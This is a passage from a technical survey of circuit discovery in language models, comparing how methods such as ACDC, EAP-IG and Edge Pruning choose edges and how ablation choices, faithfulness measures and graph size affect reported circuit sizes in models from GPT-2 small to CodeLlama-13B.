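In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on finding circuits, using the MIB benchmark. Most earlier work had tried to improve the scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and tried three new ways of choosing edges from them:

- **Bootstrapped scores.** They resampled the prompts ten times and scored the edges each time. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1 per cent of the edges with non-negligible scores were positive in some samples and negative in others. They kept only edges whose scores were consistent.
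- **A positive-score ratio.** They filled a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores, and the rest with the largest scores of either sign.
- **Integer programming.** Instead of adding one edge at a time, they used an optimiser to find the connected set of k edges with the highest total score.

They measured the results in two ways, both based on a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. One is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness (lower is better). With integer programming and the positive-score ratio, this area shrank in four of six combinations of model and task and grew in the other two. On IOI, it fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for GPT-2 small but rose from 0.0658 to 0.0760 for Gemma-2 2B.

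The other measure is the area under the curve, which is higher the more strongly circuits favour the right answer. Integer programming with bootstrapped scores improved it in four of the six cases. The largest gain was from 2.27 to 2.51, for Qwen-2.5 on IOI.

These changes are small, and some make the results worse. Nikankin and colleagues call the gains from integer programming modest. The optimiser found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the step-by-step method did, but they weren't much more faithful, which suggests that the scores are now the main limit on faithfulness. Bootstrapping on its own cut the error for Gemma-2 on IOI from 0.056 to 0.035 but raised it for Qwen-2.5 from 0.025 to 0.285. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no entry was a clear winner and that the best method depends on the measure.

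None of this shows whether better selection makes a circuit of a given size more faithful, because the competition's published scores combine results at nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the graph. On a linear scale, sizes from 10 to 50 per cent make up four-fifths of that range, so the scores mostly describe circuits far larger than anyone would try to read. A method could do much better at 1 per cent and hardly change its overall score.

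### What small circuits tend to leave out

The cut-off is one reason automatic searches often miss the parts of a model that make the right answer less likely, such as the two negative name mover heads in IOI.

When ACDC optimised logit difference, it didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold. Removing them raises the logit difference, so the search counts this as an improvement. With KL divergence, ACDC kept them, but only at very low thresholds. They are in the 443-edge circuit but not in the nine-head one, which can do the task without them even though they affect how confident the model is.

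A small circuit can therefore look better than the model it came from. Conmy and colleagues found small IOI circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model, but this didn't happen with large circuits. The competition's second measure has the same problem. Its values above 2 on IOI come from circuits that favour the right name far more strongly than the model does.

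Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by the absolute value of their scores so that negative edges would have a fair chance of selection. This is only a partial solution. They suspect that their circuit for naming categories scored well partly because it lacked important negative heads, while Nikankin and colleagues warn that a circuit with too many negative edges can also misrepresent the model. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) calculate each head's contribution directly instead of estimating it from gradients, and report that this recovers negative heads better. They count their circuits in heads, so the sizes can't be compared with the edge counts here.

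Before accepting a small circuit size, a reader should check whether the search ranked edges by signed or absolute score, and whether the circuit's logit difference is higher than the full model's. If it is higher, the search has probably removed some of the parts that lower the logit difference.

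## Check the test: prompts, ablation and the pass mark

A circuit's size is hard to interpret without knowing which test the circuit passed. Thirteen attention heads are enough to roughly match GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI. Wang and colleagues reported 26 because they also wanted the circuit to keep behaving like the model when the same parts were removed from both. Changing the prompts, the replacement values or the pass mark can change a circuit's size or whether it passes.

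### 13 heads or 26

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the full model's average logit difference, 3.56, and the circuit's. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. For the 13-head version, which has no backup, negative or fuzzy heads, the gap is 0.1, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to include the other 13.

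They are there for completeness. A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after both lose the same heads, whichever heads those are. For a set K of heads in the circuit,

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the right answer, and either is enough. A circuit containing just one of them is perfectly faithful. But if K is that route, the model still answers correctly and the circuit has nothing left. Something similar happens in IOI, because the model's backup heads take over when the name movers are removed, and the 13-head version has none.

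A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues couldn't test them all. When they tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, while the 13-head version was often far from it. They then built subsets one head at a time, always choosing the head that made the score worse. The scores reached 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference, and were similarly bad for the 13-head version. The extra heads therefore improve the results of the simpler tests, but neither circuit is complete.

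A completeness requirement on its own would reward adding more and more heads, so there is also a minimality requirement. For every head v in the circuit, there must be some set K that makes the following score high:

minimality = |F(circuit without K and v) − F(circuit without K)|

For most heads, K was the rest of the head's class. Every head reached at least 1 per cent of the full model's logit difference, or about 0.04 logits. This threshold is low, and the researchers could choose K separately for each head. A backup head can pass even if removing it from the intact circuit makes no difference.

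### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

When Conmy and colleagues tested their 1,041-edge transcription of the IOI circuit, it had a logit difference of 3.24, against 4.11 for the full model. That is 79 per cent instead of 87. They used 50 prompts from one template, where the original test used 15 templates, and they also ablated differently:

| Choice | Original test | Test of the edge version |
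|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| Unit of ablation | Whole heads | Single edges |
| Replacement value | Mean over corrupted prompts | Value from one corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | Each head works only at its assigned position | All positions together |
| Direction | Remove information from the original prompt | Same |
| Parts to ablate | Everything outside the circuit | Same |

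These six choices come from Miller and colleagues, who compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set. They then kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With token positions specified, the median was well over 100 per cent.
- Values from corrupted prompts gave lower scores than means did.
- Treating all token positions alike lowered the score.
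- Taking the mean over more prompts raised it.
- Prompts that start with the repeated name scored higher than prompts that start with the answer.

The median above 100 per cent is the most troubling result, because Miller and colleagues consider that test the closest match to the original paper's claims about the circuit.

The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75 and 150, which average 112.5. The published 87 per cent comes from averaging first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by averaging the percentages for each prompt. They also found large differences between prompts, with a few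 scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The IOI circuit is thus faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

The docstring circuit's score is just as sensitive to how the circuit is tested, though the effects don't always match those for IOI. The score here was the percentage of prompts on which the correct argument ranked highest. With edge ablation, the circuit scored much higher when ablated edges were given mean values than when they were given corrupted values. Restricting heads to their assigned token positions gave low scores, whereas for IOI it gave higher ones. Miller and colleagues conclude that the docstring heads do important work at positions that the original description leaves out.

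They also tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. With corrupted values, which came from an athlete in a different sport, the circuit was right 0 per cent of the time. It did far better with means. (The researchers who found this circuit only wanted to locate where the recall happens, so the failure doesn't refute them.)

### Zero ablation against corrupted values

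If ablation is part of the search, the choice of replacement value can change the circuit's size. In the docstring runs from the last section, switching from corrupted values to zeros gave a larger but less faithful circuit, with 177 edges instead of 98. A reader who saw only the sizes might assume the larger circuit was more thorough.

Zeros sometimes work better than corrupted values. On the induction task, Conmy and colleagues generally got circuits closer to the full model with zeros. They weren't sure why, but suggested that zeros may do more to disrupt the parts of a model that work against the right answer.

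Tracr compiles a simple program directly into a transformer's weights, so researchers know the right circuit in advance. One Tracr model reads a list of letters and calculates, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". ACDC found the reference circuit perfectly with zero ablation but did poorly with corrupted values.

Miller and colleagues traced this failure to the reference circuit. One of its connections, from the input to an attention head, carries only each token's position in the list. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit needs the connection. A corrupted list has different letters in the same positions, so replacing the connection's values with those from a corrupted list changes nothing. When they left the connection out of the reference circuit, ACDC and two other methods all found the circuit perfectly with corrupted values. Both versions of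 the reference circuit are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

### Are the published circuits minimal?

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ran statistical tests on the four circuits from the sections above and two from Tracr models. They define minimality more strictly than Wang and colleagues did, because they require each edge to matter when the rest of the circuit is intact.

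To decide how much an edge has to matter, they measured what happens when they remove an edge that probably does nothing:

1. Add a random path to the circuit.
2. Remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times for IOI and greater-than, or 1,000 times for the smaller models.
4. Remove each of the circuit's own edges in turn and compare the change with those random ones.

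An edge counts as unnecessary if there is strong statistical evidence that removing it does not have a larger effect than 90 per cent of the random changes. A circuit fails if it has even one unnecessary edge.

There were two other strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts. In the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's scores are still statistically related to the full model's. If they are, some of the relevant computation was outside the circuit.

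| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two circuits) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Conflicting results |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the four circuits from trained models came close to equivalence. The IOI circuit beat the full model on 24 per cent of prompts, docstring on 10 per cent, greater-than on 7 per cent and induction on 3 per cent.

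Shi and colleagues give contradictory results for the docstring circuit. They mark it as minimal in their main table, but say in an appendix that only the induction and Tracr circuits passed the minimality test, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges could be distinguished from random edges.

Removing about 20 per cent of the edges from the IOI circuit, or about 50 per cent from the greater-than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. At those rates, the IOI transcription would shrink from 1,041 edges to roughly 830, and the greater-than transcription from 262 to roughly 130. Some of the removable edges may come from the transcription, since not every pair of heads it connects has to matter. The greater-than result also makes ACDC's 68-edge circuit more plausible, since many of the edges ACDC left out seem to have been unnecessary.

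The induction circuit had an advantage in Shi and colleagues' minimality test because both the test and the ACDC search that produced the circuit used zero ablation. The search deletes edges whose removal has little effect, so few such edges should remain for the test to find.

The circuits that failed are still far from arbitrary, and a larger subgraph is not necessarily more faithful. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random subgraphs with 90 per cent of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits were significantly more faithful than random subgraphs with 30 per cent.

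Tests that remove the circuit and look for damage need more care. Removing just the IOI or greater-than circuit did more harm than removing every edge in the model when the ablation used corrupted values, but not when it used zeros. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against judging a circuit by this kind of damage alone.

### 75 circuits for one task

All these tests assume one circuit per task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that a search can return very different edges when only the sample of prompts changes. The task was to copy a word. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the correct continuation was the target.

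The study used five models from Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of all four. With three samples for each of these five conditions in each model, ACDC produced 75 circuits. A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are".

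| Model | Edges in full graph | Copying circuit, average edges | Share of full graph | Overlap between samples | Agreement circuit, average edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 410 | 30.9% | 79.5% | 30 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 1,410 | 12.3% | 58.9% | 99 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 3,550 | 4.4% | 44.6% | 133 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 910 | 9.1% | 47.8% | 151 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2,260 | 2.8% | 38.5% | 386 |

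The overlap column compares copying circuits from two samples of the same frequency band, giving the edges in both circuits as a percentage of the edges in either. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges appeared in all three samples from a band.

Despite these differences, the circuits behaved alike. On prompts from another sample of the same band, they were 99.0 to 101.7 per cent as accurate as on their own sample. Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band. Edges that appeared for only one band helped 81 to 97 per cent as much on other bands' prompts as on that band's own. In the four larger models, the edges common to at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy.

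These tests might fail to detect a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules: copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. They confirmed by direct ablation that six of the models used separate parts for each rule. In those models, circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for circuits from different samples of the same rule. The edges specific to one rule also didn't help with the other.

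A single ACDC run therefore finds one of many circuits that can perform the task. The edge count is more stable than the list of edges. In Pythia-410M, for example, circuits for the rarest and the most common of the four bands averaged 4.9 and 4.1 per cent of the graph. Two studies that report circuits of similar size but with different edges may still have found the same mechanism.

The shares for different models are harder to compare, because the researchers chose a separate ACDC threshold for each model, about 0.00025 for Pythia-410M and 0.00063 for Pythia-1.4B. The two models have equally large graphs, and their word-copying circuits make up 4.4 and 2.8 per cent of them. In the runs that set the thresholds, the circuits had KL divergences of 0.29 and 0.50, so the smaller circuit was also less faithful. The lower share therefore doesn't establish that the larger model copies words with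 less machinery. On subject–verb agreement, which had its own thresholds, the larger model had the larger circuit.

This study also distinguishes edge-level from source-level scoring. In Pythia-1.4B, about a quarter of a copying circuit's edges appear in all five conditions. This shared core is right about 12 per cent of the time under edge-level scoring. Under source-level scoring, where each part in the core keeps all its outgoing connections, accuracy is 85 percentage points higher. A researcher who used source-level scoring could therefore report a circuit about a quarter of the size as faithful.

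The replacement values matter here too. With corrupted values, as in the search, the copying circuits in the three largest models averaged 88 to 96 per cent accuracy. With zero ablation, their accuracy fell to near chance.

### Circuits for a single prompt

Most of the circuits so far describe how a model handles a whole set of prompts. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look instead for the edges behind a model's answer to one prompt. They compared the two kinds of circuit on IOI in GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG and keeping 1,000 of the 32,491 edges in each circuit. The task circuit recovered about 65 per cent of the model's performance on the dataset. The single-prompt circuits, each tested on its own prompt, recovered less than 50 per cent on average.

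This doesn't show that one sentence needs more edges than the whole task. EAP-IG's scores are noisy on a single prompt, and averaging over many prompts removes much of the noise. The two percentages are also calculated differently, one over the whole dataset and the other prompt by prompt, and the two-prompt example above shows how much the results can differ.

A task circuit and a single-prompt circuit of the same size also explain different things, so they are not necessarily equally simple explanations. A task circuit of 1,000 edges shows which connections GPT-2 small generally uses to pick the right name. An edge that matters for only a few names or phrasings gets a low average score and is left out. A single-prompt circuit of 1,000 edges shows which connections produced "Mary" in one sentence. It can include edges that depend on that sentence's wording, and it doesn't have to work on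 any other sentence.

Wu and Barez also studied MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, in a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters and 386,713 edges. The usual faithfulness formula often broke down on these questions. In one example, the score was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The full model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on a corrupted version, and the circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gives a faithfulness of 215 per cent. They replaced it with

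faithfulness = 1 − min(|m(full) − m(circuit)| / |m(full) − m(corrupted)|, 1)

where m(corrupted) is the full model's score on the corrupted question. The circuit is off by 0.14, which is more than the 0.12 between the model's two scores, so its faithfulness is now 0. The new measure always lies between 0 and 1, and overshooting costs as much as falling short.

By this measure, ordinary EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges, or 52 per cent of the graph, to reach an average of 0.6 on single MMLU questions. Wu and Barez reached the same average with 5,000 edges, or 1.3 per cent. They had another language model write nine paraphrases of each question, ran EAP-IG on all ten versions, and kept the circuit that was most faithful on the original. So at least for circuits of this quality, ordinary EAP-IG needed most of its 200,000 edges because its search was weak, not because the questions were hard.

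The 1.3 per cent figure needs some caution, because the method picks the best of ten circuits using the same score that it reports. Extra attempts can raise that score by luck but cannot lower it. Wu and Barez checked for this on a randomly chosen IOI prompt, comparing its 500-edge circuits with a task circuit of the same size. All of these circuits shared 66 edges, which suggests a common core, but those edges make up only 13 per cent of each circuit.

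## Check the total: edge-pruned circuits in a 13-billion-parameter model

The 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B is a far smaller share of its model's edges than any of the GPT-2 circuits above. That share depends on how the search worked and how many edges the full model has, so a tiny percentage can result from a small circuit or a large model.

### How Edge Pruning works

ACDC tests edges one at a time, and EAP scores each edge as if all the others stayed in place. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to take account of how edges work together, so their method, Edge Pruning, adjusts all of them at once. Every edge gets a mask *z*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets what passes along it:

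value passed on = z × original value + (1 − z) × corrupted value

In the miniature model from the first section, head A contributes 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. With a mask of 1, MLP B receives the 3, and with a mask of 0 it receives the 1. With a mask of 0.25 it receives 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5.

Training changes only the masks, not the model's weights. It aims for a low KL divergence from the full model and a sparsity close to a target, which rises gradually from zero. Runs tend to end slightly below the target, so it can be set above 100 per cent to keep pushing sparsity up. The target for CodeLlama was 120 per cent.

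Each node also has a mask, and an edge is kept only if its own mask and its source node's mask are both on. High sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone.

Training pushes the masks towards 0 or 1, but some end up in between. The last step is to average all the masks and choose the cut-off that keeps that share of them. If the average is 0.012, the highest 1.2 per cent become 1 and the rest become 0. The size of the circuit therefore depends partly on the user's target and partly on how training went. The procedure does not look for the smallest circuit that reaches a given faithfulness.

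### Smaller circuits in GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues first tried Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small. For IOI they used 30 templates, with 200 prompts to search for circuits and 36,084 others to test them. Edge Pruning found a circuit with 98.8 per cent sparsity that was as faithful as ACDC's circuit with 96.8 per cent.

When sparsities are near 100 per cent, it is easier to compare the share of edges kept than the share removed. Edge Pruning's circuit keeps 1.2 per cent of the edges, and the other circuit keeps 3.2 per cent. The latter has 2.65 times as many edges, roughly 1,040 compared with 390.

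They also compared the methods at the same sparsity, 96.6 per cent:

| Method | KL divergence | Search time, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better. Its advantage was smaller on easier tasks, such as IOI with a single template.

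Twelve runs with different random starting points gave circuits of nearly the same size and faithfulness, but the edges varied more. For most pairs of circuits, 50 to 70 per cent of the edges found in at least one of the two were in both.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) reran Edge Pruning on IOI and took the smallest circuit they tested that was at least 85 per cent faithful. Three runs gave 256, 268 and 268 edges, about 0.8 per cent of the graph. The smallest EAP-IG circuit to meet that threshold had 6,498 edges. That is a fifth of the graph, so the size was probably preset, and a somewhat smaller circuit might also have passed. An ACDC circuit with 402 edges was 89 per cent faithful.

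The small circuits usually fail to reproduce the model's mistakes, a weakness that the usual scores don't show. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on just under 1 per cent of these prompts, and an explanation of the model should account for those mistakes too. On those prompts, under mean ablation, the Edge Pruning circuits made the same mistake as the model only 11.4 per cent of the time and otherwise gave the right answer. The much larger EAP-IG circuit reproduced 41.7 per cent of the mistakes.

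Zhang and colleagues then added 63 head-position pairs to the 26-head circuit found by hand. The enlarged circuit reproduced 75 per cent of the model's mistakes, up from 14 per cent, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit typically reproduced only 29 per cent of the mistakes. A circuit that has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers may therefore need to be more than three times as large.

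### Two circuits in CodeLlama-13B

For their large model, Bhaskar and colleagues used a version of CodeLlama-13B trained to follow instructions. Its task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)" as True or False. They used two prompts, one with an instruction to evaluate the expression and the other (the few-shot prompt) with three solved examples and no instruction. They ran Edge Pruning once for each prompt and also tested the edges the two circuits shared.

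| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Same answer as full model, instruction | Same answer as full model, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

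On its own prompt, each circuit comes within three percentage points of the model's accuracy. But the "same answer" columns, which the paper calls exact match, show that the instruction circuit disagrees with the model on one prompt in ten. If every answer is either True or False, the model must be right and the circuit wrong on about 6.4 per cent of all prompts, and the reverse on about 3.6 per cent. These disagreements partly cancel out in the accuracy figure.

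Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much the same mechanism for both prompts. The two circuits share 653 edges, which is 62.7 per cent of the instruction circuit, while two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average. But the shared edges are only 35 per cent of all the edges that appear in at least one of the two circuits. By the same measure, the repeated GPT-2 runs overlapped by 50 to 70 per cent, though in a different model and at lower sparsity. With only one CodeLlama run per prompt, we can't tell how much of the difference between the two circuits comes from the prompts and how much from chance.

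The accuracy figures are better evidence for a common mechanism, since each circuit works reasonably well on the other's prompt and the shared edges alone stay above chance on both. They also show that 1,041 edges is a rough figure, because removing 388 of them lowers accuracy on the instruction prompt by less than seven points.

Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region of the circuits they found, built around two of the model's 1,600 heads. In "True and False", the first head attends from "and" back to "True". The second attends from "False" back to "and" and reads what the first head wrote there. Together they may compute the expression's value. The same pattern appears when a long bracketed expression replaces "True", so the model might predict the bracketed expression's value and check it later. The researchers present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

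### The same count in a much larger graph

The transcribed IOI circuit also has 1,041 edges. That number is 3.2 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small's graph but 0.027 per cent of those in CodeLlama's. The percentages make the CodeLlama circuit look more than a hundred times simpler, but a person reading it has just as many connections to explain.

The percentages differ because the full graph grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. Each head has three inputs, and on average about half of the model's heads come early enough to feed them. For a model with *N* heads in total, this gives

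edges ≈ 3 × N × N/2 = 1.5N²

The estimate is 31,104 edges for GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and 3.84 million for CodeLlama. Both are close to the exact totals. CodeLlama has 11 times as many heads as GPT-2 small and 119 times as many edges.

Sparsity can therefore rise while the circuit stays the same size. The table applies the edge formula from the section on units to four models and shows what sparsity a 1,041-edge circuit would have in each:

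| Model | Heads | Edges in full graph | Sparsity with 1,041 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 32,491 | 96.80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 272 | 127,654 | 99.18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 386,713 | 99.73% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 1,600 | 3,877,661 | 99.97% |

The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to the size of its graph. Gemma 3 4B has about four times as many parameters as Llama 3.2 1B but only a third as many edges, because it has eight heads per layer instead of 32. Pythia-1B also has fewer heads than the smaller Pythia-410M, which helps explain why circuits take up a larger share of the 1B model in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

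Two circuits that keep the same percentage of their models' edges aren't necessarily equally simple. At 3.2 per cent, a CodeLlama circuit would have about 124,000 edges, and at 0.027 per cent, a GPT-2 small circuit would have nine. A paper should give both the raw count, which shows how much there is to read, and the percentage, which shows how much of the model the task can do without.

Bhaskar and colleagues found their typical GPT-2 circuits too big to draw, so they drew two of the sparsest. The greater-than circuit had 99.77 per cent sparsity, or roughly 75 edges. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name had 99.79 per cent sparsity and was right only 55 per cent of the time.

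### Which edges belong in the total?

The edge formula gives 3,877,661 edges for CodeLlama's 40 layers of 40 heads, but the paper's table lists 3,872,820. The difference of 4,841 equals the number of edges that start at the embedding (121 in each of the 40 layers, plus one to the output). Elsewhere the paper gives the total as 3.88 million, which is closer to the formula's figure than to the table's.

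This hardly affects the percentage, since 1,041 edges are 0.027 per cent of either total. It could matter more for the circuit's size, because we can't tell from the match whether Edge Pruning could remove the embedding's edges. If it couldn't, the working circuit also includes 4,841 edges that are missing from its count, more than four times the published number.

Leaving out the q/k/v split would have a larger effect. CodeLlama would then have 1,316,061 edges, and 1,041 is 0.08 per cent of that.

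### Later circuits in large models

Most later edge-level circuits in models with a billion or more parameters are much bigger than CodeLlama's. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, a word like "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", and a word like "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". They used EAP-IG and chose the smallest circuit they tested that was at least 85 per cent faithful.

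They ranked connections between parts without separating queries, keys and values, but they also give the number of underlying edges:

| Model | Connections | Underlying edges | Share of all connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 3,188 | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 42,230 | 7.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 12,570 | 10.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 28,099 | 1.7% |

(The shares use the edge formula without the q/k/v split. For Qwen, this reproduces the paper's own figure of 1.74 per cent.)

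Qwen's circuit has the smallest share of its model's connections, but more than twice as many connections as Gemma's. On sentences from another dataset, it was the least accurate of the four circuits, at 33 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the full model and 70 per cent for Gemma's circuit. But when the target words were also changed to names, Qwen's circuit was the most accurate of the four, at 52 per cent. The Llama count may be too high, because the circuit reached 92 per cent faithfulness and the tested sizes were far apart.

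In the same study, removing just the 20 highest-ranked connections from each of the four full models brought faithfulness below 10 per cent. No other set of 20 that Punzo and colleagues tried did comparable damage. These 20 connections are necessary for the task, but they can't do it on their own, so 20 is not the size of the circuit. Some may not be specific to the task. One of the most important runs from the input to the first MLP, and cutting it could well disrupt many other behaviours.

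Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, looked for the edges that carry the effect of a steering vector, which is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They also required 85 per cent faithfulness:

| Model | Edges in circuit | Edges searched | Share | Edges in whole model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 900 | 8,790 | 10.2% | 50,610 | 1.8% |
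| Llama 3.2 3B | 13,500 | 124,441 | 10.8% | 389,971 | 3.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16,100 | 195,865 | 8.2% | 1,022,815 | 1.6% |

The search covered only the layers from the steering vector onwards, because steering changes nothing before that point. The published shares of about 10 per cent therefore can't be compared with shares of a whole model. The whole-model totals in the table come from the edge formula. In these models, several heads share the same key and value, so the formula counts each shared input once, which exactly reproduces the totals of Cheng and colleagues. Counting shared inputs again for every head would give Llama 3.2 3B 693,267 edges instead of 389,971.

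These circuits have up to 40 times as many edges as the instruction circuit in CodeLlama. That ratio doesn't measure how much more complicated it is to tell people from things than to evaluate Boolean expressions, because the tasks had different tests and EAP-IG tends to need more edges than Edge Pruning. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG needed about 25 times as many edges to meet the same faithfulness requirement. Wu and Barez's results on single exam questions also suggest that many large counts result from weak searches.

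### Scoring edges before pruning them

Edge Pruning takes a lot of memory and compute in large models. The masks give each part its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the model has to store those outputs separately instead of as one running sum. Each CodeLlama run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) reduces the memory needed for a related method, DiscoGP, so that it grows with the third power of the number of layers and heads instead of the fourth.

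Another option, which Bhaskar and colleagues suggested, is to run a fast method first. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, score all the edges with EAP and discard only the weakest. They then use the scores to set the starting values of the masks and run Edge Pruning on what remains. They compared the three methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, at about 94 per cent sparsity:

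| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 69.8% | 3.13 | – | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 77.2% | 3.48 | 0.190 | 49 minutes |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 3.42 | 0.188 | 26 minutes |

The hybrid takes 46 per cent less time than Edge Pruning and gives nearly the same results. It also keeps all four S-inhibition heads, some of which EAP loses when used alone to reach high sparsity. These heads work together with others, so their individual scores are low, but a lenient first cut leaves them in for the second stage.

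The hybrid is faster but does not find smaller circuits. At 94 per cent sparsity its circuits have roughly 1,950 edges, about five times as many as the 98.8 per cent sparse circuit that Edge Pruning found for IOI. Gu and colleagues tested the hybrid only on IOI in GPT-2 small, where Edge Pruning already takes less than an hour. It is still unknown whether the hybrid would save as much time in a model the size of CodeLlama.

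## When the units are neurons or learned features

The edge counts in the last section treat each head and each MLP as a single part, although one MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. Splitting parts into smaller units can raise a circuit's count while reducing how much of the model it includes. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a greater-than circuit that uses five of the model's twelve MLPs and keeps 4,570 of their 15,360 neurons. The MLP portion of this circuit can therefore be counted as 5 MLPs or 4,570 neurons, and the larger count excludes about 70 per cent of the neurons in those five MLPs.

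### Pruning heads, MLPs and neurons together

Like Edge Pruning, this method trains masks that mix original values with corrupted ones, but it masks nodes instead of edges. It uses about 55,000 masks, covering whole attention layers, whole MLPs, heads and single neurons. Removing an MLP also removes all the neurons inside it. The user sets a separate penalty for each kind of unit, so the circuit sizes depend partly on those settings.

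| Task | Heads (of 144) | MLPs (of 12) | MLP neurons (of 36,864) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 28 | 5 | 4,570 | 0.006 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 37 | 3 | 1,333 | 0.49 |
| IOI | 21 | 12 | 24,564 | 0.61 |

The IOI circuit has the fewest heads and by far the most neurons. (The paper's main table lists 12,300 active neurons for IOI, but the layer-by-layer counts show that this is the number removed.) One way to account for both columns is a weighted edge count, which counts each edge in proportion to how much of its source is in the circuit.

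The 21 heads are all in the first layer or the last three, so they are not a trimmed version of the 26 that Wang and colleagues found. The circuit has none of the induction or S-inhibition heads from the middle of the model. The corrupted prompts may explain this. If they change the names but repeat one in the same place, the removed heads still signal where the repeat is. The circuit is also less faithful than the 41-head circuit that Edge Pruning found in the same comparison, which had a KL divergence of 0.36.

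Haider and colleagues don't search for edges, so their circuits show which parts matter but not which of them exchange information.

### Sparse feature circuits

Learned features provide an even larger pool of units. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. Unlike a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a single vector from itself:

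vector = sum of (activity × direction) over the active features + constant + error

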